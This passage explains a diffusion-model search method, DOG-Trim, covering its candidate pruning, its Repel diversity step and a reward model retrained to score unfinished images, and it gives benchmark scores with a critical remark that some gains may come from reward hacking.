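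One experiment tested different ways of dividing a fixed search budget between trying new starting noises and making variations of the best candidate so far. The division made almost no difference, as one would expect if new noises lead to similar images anyway. Making the candidates more varied made new noises the better use of the budget.

DOG-Trim starts with many candidates and drops the lower-scoring half every seven steps of a 35-step run. With the compute needed for six complete images, it can start about 15 candidates, not counting the compute used to score them. Two additions make the early choices of which candidates to keep more useful.

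The first, called Repel, pushes the candidates apart while their layouts are forming. The network represents each patch of an image as a list of features. For a patch with features $o_i$, Repel finds the most similar patch $o_j$ in any other candidate and, if the similarity is above 0.7, replaces $o_i$ with

$$o_i' = o_i + \alpha\,(o_i - o_j)$$

Yu and colleagues used $\alpha = 3$. Larger values increased variety further but lowered average quality. Applying Repel late in sampling can cause visible artefacts.

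The second addition retrains the reward model to score unfinished images. Ordinary reward models give higher scores to early images with hard, cartoon-like edges, even when a blurrier candidate would turn out better. Yu and colleagues generated four images for each of 5,000 prompts and trained the reward model to predict the final score from intermediate images. The rank agreement between scores after seven steps and final scores (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) rose from 0.26 to 0.41.

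Each column below uses the same reward for searching and for evaluation:

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random image | 0.3029 | 22.61 | 0.994 |
| Best-of-6 | 0.3211 | 23.26 | 1.385 |
| DOG-Trim | 0.3314 | 23.35 | 1.682 |

Yu and colleagues claim about twice the improvement of the best existing method, but in this comparison it is 1.1 to 1.8 times as large, depending on the reward. The scores also guided the search, so some of the improvement may be reward hacking, and the paper shows winning images with oversized heads and needlessly complicated backgrounds.

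More varied candidates account for only part of the gain. On a separate set of prompts, adding Repel to the basic pruning method raised ImageReward from 1.582 to 1.603, while adding the retrained reward model raised it to 1.820. Repel helped more on HPSv2.1 (from 0.3338 to 0.3409) but slightly lowered PickScore. For ImageReward at least, recognizing good candidates early helped the search more than having more varied ones.

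Yu and colleagues add that search helps less on models already trained on human preferences, but they give no figures. VIDD's student models on DNA and β-sheets showed a similar pattern.
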